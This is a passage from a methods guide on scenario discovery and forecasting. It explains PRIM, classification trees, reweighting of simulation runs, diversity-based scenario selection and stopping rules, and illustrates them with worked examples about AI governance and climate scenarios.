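2. For each factor, consider removing a thin slice from the top or bottom of its range, such as a tenth of the remaining runs.
3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, and keep a record of every box along the way.

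With five factors, PRIM can choose from ten slices at the first step. Removing the 100 runs with the slowest research leaves 194 failures in 900 runs, or 21.6%. Removing the 100 runs with the longest leads leaves 190 failures, or 21.1%. Removing the 100 runs with the fastest research leaves 140, or 15.6%. If no other slice does better, PRIM removes the slowest-research runs. The method is "patient" because each cut is small. This limits the damage from one poor cut, and PRIM can also try adding slices back at the end.

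After about 18 cuts, the box contains 150 runs, and the plan fails in 120 of them. In this box, AI speeds up research more than eightfold and the leading developer is less than ten months ahead. Two measures describe how good the box is:

Case coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 120 / 200 = 60%

Density = failures in the box / all runs in the box = 120 / 150 = 80%

Case coverage measures what share of the failures fall in the box, and density measures how often the plan fails under the box's conditions. The plan fails in 20% of all runs, so failure is four times as common in the box as in the whole set. The conditions also suggest that the plan fails because six months is too long when research is so fast, and because the leader's rivals are too close for it to wait.

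### Choosing how far to shrink the box

The analyst doesn't have to use that box. The table shows several from the same search, with rounded limits and numbers of runs.

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Case coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Speedup over 4 | 700 | 180 | 90% | 26% |
| Speedup over 6, lead under 14 months | 350 | 150 | 75% | 43% |
| Speedup over 8, lead under 10 months | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
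| Speedup over 9, lead under 8 months | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Shrinking the box raises the density but lowers the case coverage. A government that would shut down data centres when these conditions arise might prefer the smallest box, because false alarms would be expensive. For a cheap precaution, such as training more inspectors, the box with 350 runs might be better. The number of conditions also matters, because a description with seven is hard to remember or explain. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) notes that no all-purpose formula can balance these aims, so PRIM produces many boxes and the user chooses among them.

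The box with 150 runs leaves out 80 failures, so the analyst can set its runs aside and search the other 850. Suppose PRIM finds a second box with at least eight leading developers and a low inspection budget, where the plan fails in 48 of 64 runs. Together, the two boxes have a case coverage of 168 / 200 = 84% and a density of 168 / 214 = 79%. The team should read the remaining 32 failures one by one, because some may have unexpected causes.

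Given the first box, the team could revise the plan to keep inspectors in the companies permanently, then run it in the same 1,000 futures. Suppose the revision prevents 130 of the 200 failures but causes 20 new ones in which a spy among the inspectors steals a model. That leaves 90 failures, which the team can search for a new box.

### Could the box be luck?

PRIM tries many cuts and keeps the best ones, so it may restrict a factor that has no real effect. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to methods of this kind, describes two checks from Bryant and Lempert's paper.

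The resampling test runs PRIM on random subsets of the data and counts how often it restricts each factor. The quasi-p-value test removes one restriction, which enlarges the box, and calculates how likely the original box would be to reach its density by chance if that restriction made no difference.

For example, suppose PRIM also restricts the inspectors' budget, which leaves 140 runs with 114 failures, a density of 81% compared with 80% without the restriction. If each run had an 80% chance of failure, 140 runs would contain at least 114 failures 38% of the time, so the analyst should drop the restriction. Dropping the limit on the lead would produce a box of 300 runs with 150 failures, a density of 50%. At that failure rate, 150 runs would almost never contain at least 120 failures, so that limit should stay.

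The test is only "quasi" because PRIM derived the restrictions from the same runs, which makes them seem more significant than they are. A cleaner check is to make 100 new runs inside the finished box. If the box's true density is 80%, the density in the new runs should usually be between 72% and 88%.

Scenario discovery is unsuitable for a small series of tabletop games. Suppose a plan fails in four of 20 games, and the organisers recorded ten yes-or-no conditions that had nothing to do with the result. If yes and no were equally likely for each condition in each game, there is a 74% chance that all four failures share the same answer on at least one condition. The organisers could easily mistake that condition for the cause.

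### When a renewable energy target becomes too expensive

Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to find out when it would be unacceptably expensive. They varied nine factors in a Latin hypercube sample of 882 runs. The cost was too high in 89 runs, or 10%, according to EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial that reanalyses their data.

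The tutorial examines a PRIM box that contains 87 runs, 67 of them too expensive. This gives a case coverage of 75% and a density of 77%. The box restricts four factors:

| Factor | Range sampled | Range in the box | Restricted in resamples | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass (million tons) | 450 to 1,000 | Below 756 | 10 of 10 | Under 0.001% |
| Response of transport demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | Above −0.42 | 10 of 10 | Under 0.001% |
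| Backstop price of biomass (dollars per ton) | 90 to 200 | Above 150 | 10 of 10 | Under 0.001% |
| Production cost of biofuel (dollars per unit) | 67 to 134 | Above 73 | 9 of 10 | 16% |

The policy therefore tends to become too expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the backstop price is high, and people keep buying almost as much fuel when its price rises.

The two tests give conflicting results for the production cost. PRIM restricted it in nine of ten resamples, but the higher density from this restriction could easily have arisen by chance. The resamples all come from the same 882 runs, so an accidental pattern in those runs can turn up in most of the resamples. The tutorial drops this restriction, which raises the case coverage slightly to 76% and lowers the density to 72%. PRIM found no good second box for the other 21 expensive runs.

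Six of the nine original factors do not appear in the final description, including the two about oil supply. A workshop that chose its axes in advance might well have picked one of those two.

### What counts as failure

The box depends on where the analyst draws the line between success and failure. Suppose the team in the AI example decides that the inspection plan fails only if superintelligence arrives before any inspector does. This might reduce the failures from 200 to 90, with 84 of the 90 in the original box. The box's case coverage would rise to 93%, but its density would fall to 56%. The team should repeat the search with several definitions of failure and see which conditions keep appearing. If the plan has several goals, searching separately for each one can show whether the goals fail under different conditions.

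In some of the 120 failures in the box, perhaps no available plan would have worked. Uncertain Futures describes an alternative, which is to count a run as a failure when its plan does much worse than the best plan for that future. This picks out the cases where a better choice would have helped.

### Diagonal boundaries

PRIM's boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they describe diagonal boundaries poorly. Suppose inspections take 0 to 12 months to set up, superintelligence takes 0 to 12 months to arrive, and all combinations are equally likely. The plan fails whenever superintelligence comes first, so the failures fill a triangle on a chart of the two times.

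A box in which superintelligence takes less than six months and inspections take more than six has a density of 100% but a case coverage of only 50%. Moving the limits to eight and four months raises the coverage to 78% and lowers the density to 88%. No box can reach 100% on both measures. But if the analyst adds the set-up time minus the arrival time as a new factor, the single condition that this difference is greater than zero describes every failure.

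When nobody knows which factors to combine, a computer can rotate the axes to fit the data better. This may produce conditions such as "0.6 times the speedup minus 0.4 times the lead", which officials would find hard to use.

PRIM can also miss better results because it always takes the cut that looks best at each step. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) proposes combining many searches, each run on a randomly varied version of the data.

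### Yes-or-no factors

PRIM needs an adjustment for yes-or-no factors, which are common in studies of AI, because removing one answer can discard half of the runs. Suppose one factor in the AI example is whether the government is cautious, and 125 of the 200 failures occur in the 500 runs where it isn't. Removing the runs with cautious governments raises the density from 20% to 25%, more than removing any thin slice does, but it also discards 75 failures.

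Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend dividing the gain in density by the number of runs removed. Removing the runs with cautious governments then gains 1 percentage point per 100 runs, while removing those with the slowest research gains 1.6 points, so PRIM removes the slowest-research runs first. In a test with 20,000 runs of an energy model and 46 factors of different types, PRIM found boxes with better case coverage and density using the adjusted rule than using the original one.

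### Classification trees

A classification tree, often called CART after the standard algorithm, splits the runs into two groups by one condition, such as whether the speedup is above eight, then splits each group again. Every run ends up in exactly one final group, whereas PRIM describes only the runs inside its boxes.

On the renewable energy data, the tutorial's tree produced eight groups. The best one contained 54 of the 89 expensive runs, a case coverage of 61%, with a density of 64%. PRIM's box was better on both measures. But the tree also showed where the policy was safe, because three of its groups, with 618 runs in total, contained no expensive runs. A government may find this as useful as a description of the failures.

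ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, compared PRIM and CART with a tree that can make diagonal splits. They generated 10,000 points for each of two shapes, a tilted rectangle and a barbell (two discs joined by a bar), and blurred the edges.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Case coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
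| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | Diagonal tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Diagonal tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues still prefer PRIM. The diagonal tree did slightly better on the rectangle, but its rules were harder to understand, and it failed to find the four straight lines that define the shape. The preference depends partly on how much simplicity is worth. The test also covers only two simple shapes and one kind of diagonal tree, so a better one may exist.

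Another advantage of trees is that one tree can separate more than two outcomes, such as control by elected governments, by one company or by an AI. PRIM normally needs a separate search for each outcome, and the resulting boxes may overlap. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared methods on a case with five kinds of future, found that none was clearly best, and suggest using several together.

### Results depend on the sampled ranges

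No algorithm can find failures in conditions that the team never ran. If the team in the AI example had sampled speedups only from 1 to 6, the plan might have failed in 36 of 500 runs, or 7%, and the algorithm could not have found the box with speedups above 8. The analyst should also check whether a box reaches the edge of a sampled range. The box in the example ends at a speedup of 11 only because the sampling stopped there, and the plan would probably fail at 15 too.

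The results also depend on the sampling weights within each range. Case coverage and density are shares of runs, not probabilities of real-world events. Suppose speedups above eight deserve half the weight they received. Runs with those speedups account for 150 of the 200 failures, including all 120 in the box. Counting each of these as half a failure lowers case coverage to 60 / (75 + 50) = 48%. Density stays at 80%, because every run in the box loses half its weight.

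### Grouping whole trajectories

Labelling runs by their final outcome ignores how they got there. Behaviour-based scenario discovery groups runs that develop in similar ways, then uses an algorithm such as PRIM to look for the starting conditions behind each group.

Suppose a model records the share of important government decisions that AI systems make:

| Run | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
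| Gradual | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Sudden | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Partial | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

If failure means a share above 80% in 2034, the gradual and sudden runs belong together. If the analyst instead adds up the differences between runs in each year, the gradual run belongs with the partial one, because it is 40 points from that run and 70 from the sudden one. This second grouping is more useful for designing an early warning system, since officials could notice the change by 2030 in both the gradual and partial runs, while the first is better for estimating how often AI systems end up making more than 80% of these decisions. Using yearly differences removes the need to choose a failure threshold, but the analyst then has to choose how to measure similarity and how many groups to form.

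### Picking scenarios that differ

A box covers a range of conditions, so to publish a scenario, the team has to choose a single run from it and write that run up as a story. The run should usually come from the middle of the box, because a run near the edge may end differently if conditions change slightly. The team should publish the box's limits, case coverage and density with the story, so that readers know how many other runs it represents.

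If the team has more candidate scenarios than it can publish, it can choose the ones that differ most. One rule is to pick the set whose two closest scenarios are as far apart as possible, which keeps out near-duplicates. But the result depends on how the team measures distance. Suppose it has five candidates, each scored from 0 to 10 on the speed of AI progress and on how concentrated development is in a few companies.

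| Candidate | Speed | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 2 |
| E | 10 | 4 |

The team wants to publish three scenarios. The best set includes A and B under each of the following measures, but the third scenario depends on the measure.

| Set | Smallest straight-line distance | Smallest sum of differences | Average straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
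| A, B and C | 7.1 | **10** | 9.4 |
| A, B and D | **7.3** | 9 | 10.0 |
| A, B and E | 6.0 | 6 | **10.3** |

For example, D differs from A by 7 points in speed and 2 in concentration. The straight-line distance is √(7² + 2²) ≈ 7.3, and the sum of the differences is 9. Squaring gives extra weight to one large difference, which favours D over the moderate scenario C. Averaging the distances favours E, because its long distance from A offsets its being quite close to B. The choice of formula therefore decides whether readers see a future with fast progress and many competing companies.

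Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a measure that combines the smallest and average distances:

Diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × average distance

With straight-line distances, the team would choose D if w is below about 0.8 and E if it is higher. If the team added the arrival date of superintelligence to its list of features, it would in effect count speed twice. Scores should also have comparable scales, or a factor measured in dollars could outweigh one measured in months because its numbers are larger.

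*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, by Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, used this kind of analysis to show that the IPCC's emissions storylines could have been more diverse. A larger set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Carlsen and Talebian assessed existing scenario sets and point to a trade-off between covering more possibilities and avoiding redundant scenarios.

### Combining diversity with vulnerability

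A diverse set of scenarios may miss the futures in which a plan fails, while scenarios chosen because the plan fails in them may be very similar. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, propose a method for selecting scenarios that both differ from one another and show where a plan fails.

Eker and Kwakkel first keep only the runs in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range, then choose the most diverse set of scenarios from those. They tested the approach on a simplified lake pollution problem. Searching for new plans with the chosen scenarios produced more robust plans, and a wider variety of trade-offs between goals, than searching with a single reference scenario.

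Suppose the inspection plan works in scenario A and fails in the other four. If the team considers only the failures and maximises the smallest straight-line distance, it will choose B, C and E. These three can help the team improve the plan, but a reader could conclude that the plan never works. Adding A as a fourth scenario would correct this and show which conditions the plan needs to succeed.

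## What a set of scenarios can and cannot show

The inspection plan failed in four of the five candidate scenarios but in only 20% of the simulated futures. A reader could easily mistake the first result for an 80% chance of failure, and even the 20% depends on how often the team sampled each kind of starting point.

### A database of whatever people sent in

Climate researchers face this problem on a larger scale. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scenario collections behind successive IPCC reports grew from four scenarios to 1,184. The collections are not random samples. The database for the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, for example, holds 414 scenarios that modelling teams already had and chose to submit. If a team submits 50 variations of one scenario, each is counted separately.

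IPCC reports usually summarise a collection of scenarios by its medians and ranges. Guivarch and colleagues warn that these figures show neither how likely a result is nor how far experts agree on it, because the figures reflect only the options people chose to study. Reading the spread of results as a forecast means treating every scenario in the collection as equally probable.

Missing scenarios can also distort a comparison. The only reported scenarios that met the strictest temperature targets came from the most optimistic models. The following invented costs, given as shares of national income, show how this can distort a comparison.

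| | Looser target | Stricter target |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model | 1% | 2% |
| Pessimistic model | 3% | No solution found |
| Average of submitted scenarios | 2% | 2% |

The stricter target costs twice as much as the looser one in the only model that reached it, yet across the whole set of models it seems to cost no more. A collection of AI scenarios would have the same fault if only people who expect alignment to be easy wrote stories in which superintelligence arrives early and humans stay in control.

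Analysts can remove scenarios that contain errors. For the 1.5°C report, they checked whether each scenario had realistic emissions for 2010 and rejected any in which land use absorbed more greenhouse gas than it released in 2020. However, Guivarch and colleagues point out that a filter for inappropriate scenarios can also remove unlikely but very dangerous ones. Since nobody can compare a scenario with the true future, they define bias as a departure from the mix of scenarios (a set of target weights) that the analysts want for their question.

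### Reweighting the runs

A team that knows its sampling weights and has chosen its target weights can correct an average by weighting each run:

Weight of a run = target weight of its start / sampling weight of its start

In the earlier example, the outcome is good 80% of the time with a cautious government and 20% of the time otherwise. Suppose the team made 40 runs, 30 of them with cautious governments.

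| Start | Runs | Good outcomes | Sampling weight | Target weight | Weight per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious government | 30 | 24 | 75% | 10% | 0.133 |
| Any other | 10 | 2 | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |

Without weights, the share of good outcomes is 26 / 40 = 65%. With them, it is

(24 × 0.133 + 2 × 3.6) / (30 × 0.133 + 10 × 3.6) = 10.4 / 40 = 26%,

which is the right answer for these target weights.

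The correction has a price, because ten runs now carry 90% of the weight. The effective number of runs measures the loss:

Effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 40² / (30 × 0.133² + 10 × 3.6²) = 1,600 / 130 = 12.3

The 40 runs therefore give an estimate about as precise as 12 equally weighted runs would. If 39 of the 40 had begun with a cautious government, the effective number of runs would be 1.2. The estimate would then be about 8% or about 98%, depending on how the one remaining run ended.

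The formula covers only the loss from unequal weights. If one facilitator ran all 40 games, the results would be less certain still.

Nobody chooses sampling weights for a voluntary collection, but an analyst can group its scenarios by model and use each group's share of the collection instead. Guivarch and colleagues suggest basing weights on how much models differ, so that several near-copies of one model don't outweigh the rest. This corrects the balance between groups, but not biased selection within a group, as when a team submits only the runs that met a target.

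### A start that nobody ran

Suppose the "other" governments are either indifferent, with a target weight of 70%, or actively racing, with a target weight of 20%. In all ten of the team's other runs, the governments happened to be indifferent.

The weight for a racing government would be 0.20 / 0, which is undefined. A program might drop that start and rescale the rest, which gives (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) / 0.80 = 27.5%. This assumes that racing governments would do as well as the average of the others, but the team has no runs to support that. The effective number of runs comes out at 13, slightly higher than before, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

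Without that assumption, the team can only give a range for the overall share. The starting conditions it simulated contribute 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. Those with racing governments could add 0 to 20 more, so the overall share lies between 22% and 42%, before allowing for random variation between runs. The team can narrow this range only by running simulations with racing governments.

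### The dispute over probabilities

Reweighting needs target weights, and climate researchers have long disagreed about whether experts should supply them. The IPCC's emissions report of 2000 contained 40 scenarios from six computer models, and its authors held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that if experts gave no probabilities, the people using the scenarios would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that social futures cannot be assigned probabilities, because population, technology and politics depend on choices people have yet to make.

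Schneider was right that many users treat unlabelled scenarios as equally likely. Researchers later had experts compare ranges of emissions for 2100, two at a time, and the experts clearly did not consider the ranges equally likely. But the experts also disagreed widely with one another, which supports the other side, because the IPCC had no single expert view to publish.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes physical quantities from social ones. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing a model with temperature records since 1856. They have no comparable record for the society of 2100, which may differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of 1900. Officials also tend to believe the probabilities that suit their existing values, so publishing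 an expert consensus may not settle an argument.

Lempert and colleagues accept some uses of probability. They distinguish probabilities meant to describe the world from those that only summarise a comparison. For example, an analyst can calculate how likely severe climate damage would have to be for a different policy to become the better choice. Readers can then judge whether the damage is more or less likely than that.

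In the earlier comparison of two plans, advisers who disagreed about the probability of a cautious government could still agree on plan B if both put it below one half. If one put it at 40% and the other at 60%, they could not agree on a plan, and the probability would be worth arguing about.

This approach still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the models, the ranges and the plans. Lempert and colleagues accept this, and consider ordinary probabilities more useful where science can define a problem tightly or where there are few ways to hedge. The IPCC's 2007 Fourth Assessment Report noted that probabilistic descriptions of future societies were becoming more available. Swart and Petersen later argued that there was good reason to "agree to disagree", because the IPCC's working groups deal with different kinds of evidence.

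AI studies also mix the two kinds of quantity. Spending on computing power has a measured trend, whereas nobody has a record of how governments behave when a rival is about to build superintelligence. Expert debate may not make up for the missing record. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament on existential risk in which AI experts and superforecasters, people who have forecast short-term events unusually well, argued for months, but their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

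A study can serve both sides of the dispute by publishing the result from each starting point, then the overall share of good outcomes under several sets of weights, with a stated source for each set. In the example, a weight of 10% for cautious governments gives 26% good outcomes, and a weight of 40% gives 44%. Readers who reject both weights can calculate the share with their own.

### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

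RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, not as dates to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Officials could likewise look for AI futures that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation.

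One reason not to rely on a single date is that forecasts depend on which milestone experts are asked about. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only in 2116. The date used in a set of scenarios about "when AGI arrives" could therefore differ by 69 years depending on which of these milestones "AGI" refers to.

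They also recommend setting triggers for a review of plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or the automation of more than half of AI research. Elsewhere they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and people dispute what each milestone means at the time. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review but doesn't determine its result.

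The report largely assumes that AI investment and progress continue, though perhaps at varying rates, and does not develop a scenario of long stagnation. Planners who rely on its scenarios would need to add one.

Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the text from a human researcher's outlines, and the human team checked and revised it. The team found references to papers that don't exist, outdated facts, and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. It saw no pattern of errors that slanted the analysis, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Reviewers can catch a false reference by looking it up, but this won't reveal an idea that all three models left out. The recommendations are therefore only as strong as the arguments for them, and the report is weak evidence that no important option is missing.

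### Conditional forecasts

Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected pace of AI would change under a different level of investment. In the weighting formula, a conditional forecast is the chance of an outcome from a given start. People can discuss that forecast without agreeing on how likely the start is.

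Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses. A forecast that depends on a condition with a 10% chance of occurring has a 90% chance of never being tested. A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% when rivalry between governments is low and 30% when it is high, and governments sign a treaty whenever rivalry is low and never when it is high. Forecasters would correctly say 5% with a treaty and 30% without one, even if the treaty itself had no effect.

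To separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of rivalry, forecasters can answer the question about the treaty twice, once assuming low rivalry and once assuming high rivalry. Simulations have an advantage because organisers can impose the treaty on a random half of the runs and compare the results.

### When to stop running scenarios

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, offers a simple stopping rule:

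Chance that the next run shows a new kind of outcome ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose 43 games have produced several kinds of ending, six of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next game will end in a new way is 6 / 43, or about 14%. This is because, if any one of the 43 games had been played last, its ending would have been new only if no other game had ended the same way, which is true of six of them.

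At that rate, the organisers would need about seven more games, on average, to see another new kind of ending, which they might consider worthwhile. They could also decide in advance to stop once the estimate falls below 5%. After 43 games, that would mean no more than two endings had occurred only once.

The rule assumes that all the runs, including the next one, are independent random draws from the same mix of starts, under the same rules. The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* were neither independent nor drawn at random, so the rule would not apply to them. The estimate also applies only to the sampling weights. To get an estimate for the target weights, the team should add up the weights of the runs whose endings occurred once and divide by the sum of all the weights. If the six runs with such endings each had a weight of 0.5 and all 43 weights added up to 43, the estimate would be 3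 / 43 = 7%.

The team must also define the kinds of outcome before it sees the results. If it counts only "good" and "bad", it will soon have seen both several times and the estimate will be zero, whereas if it treats every run as unique, the estimate will stay at 100%. The team should also check the estimate at fixed points, perhaps every 20 runs, because someone who checks after every run is likely to stop when the estimate happens to be low.

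An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the set is complete, because the runs can miss a rare outcome even if every other kind has turned up repeatedly. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen outcomes are, so a team looking for catastrophes should set a much lower threshold than one collecting ideas for a workshop.

### What "comprehensive" can mean

The Good–Turing rule covers only outcomes that the simulation can produce. More runs would not have added the missing railway to *Polyscene*'s shipping scenarios. Similarly, a team could run all 512 combinations of CFG's nine factors without varying whether AI takes off suddenly.

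The IPCC's emissions report uses the term "completeness uncertainties" for whatever researchers leave out because they don't know about it, and describes these as impossible to quantify. There is also no correct list of factors to measure against, because, as Convergence Analysis notes, the right set depends on the scope and methods of the research. Researchers who call a set of scenarios comprehensive should therefore state what it covers, for example "every combination of these nine factors that our four rules allow".

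Researchers can still look for what their scenarios leave out. Lempert and colleagues suggest that a critical reviewer look for plausible models, values and strategies that the analysts neglected and that might make the recommended plan fail. Sarma and colleagues want teams of critics to go further and write scenarios in which a forecast fails. Such a team might notice that every scenario has a functioning American government, and write one in which a disputed election leaves nobody able to approve an emergency inspection. Critics work best if they gain something from finding a fault and don't share the forecasters' model of AI.

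Comparing a model with a rival can reveal assumptions that no change to its inputs would expose. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of AGI based on computing power depend on a few models, built by small teams, that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce. They recommend independent replication, models with a different structure, and a shared record of each model's assumptions. Outside checks of the *AI 2027* forecast helped move its median date by more than two years. Agreement between models is reassuring only if their numbers weren't taken from one another.

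A backtest compares a method's earlier results with what happened. Guivarch and colleagues cite a case study of American energy scenarios that used past performance to estimate the uncertainty of new projections. AI forecasters can do something similar with near-term questions. If a team gives ten ranges that should each contain the true value with 80% probability, and only four do, luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated team would do that badly less than 1% of the time if the questions are independent.

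Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. They describe an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. The results were near the top of the ranges the forecasters had considered possible. A scenario team that relied on those forecasts would have included too few futures with fast progress.

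Good results on such questions may not carry over to AGI, which would happen only once and is harder to define. A forecast can also change what happens. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around. A warning could instead prevent what it predicts. If a scenario about a stolen AI model persuades companies to improve their security, and no theft follows, a simple backtest will count the scenario as a failure. Before scoring a forecast, researchers should therefore record whether anyone acted on it.

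### Checks for a published simulation

The checks below apply to written scenarios, games and computer models. If a study doesn't answer one of the checks, readers can conclude less from it, though it can still be useful.

| Question to ask | Where the answer should appear | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study aim to show what could happen, how often, or which plan holds up? | Introduction | Percentages from scenarios chosen to test a plan |
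| Which factors vary, and which stay fixed? | List of factors and assumptions | An omitted factor could change the outcome even with all the listed ones held constant |
| Which combinations did the team remove, and why? | Published rules or code | The word "implausible" with no reasons or counts |
| How did the team choose its starts? | Methods | Every run opens in a similar crisis |
| Who or what decided the order of events? | Game rules or model description | A facilitator or language model chose freely, with no check for repetition |
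| How many different starts lie behind the runs? | Beside the number of runs | Thousands of runs from one or two starts |
| What weights lie behind each percentage? | Beside the percentage | "Most scenarios" with each scenario counted once |
| Can readers see the results for each start? | Results table or data file | Only an overall average |
| When did the team define success and failure? | A plan dated before the runs | A definition that changed after the results came in |
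| How likely is another run to show something new? | Results, with the stopping rule | "Comprehensive" with no list or measure of coverage |
| Who tried to prove the study wrong? | Reviews, replications and rival models | All the reviewers share the authors' assumptions |
| Which parts has anyone compared with real events? | Backtest | The team wrote the rules after the events |
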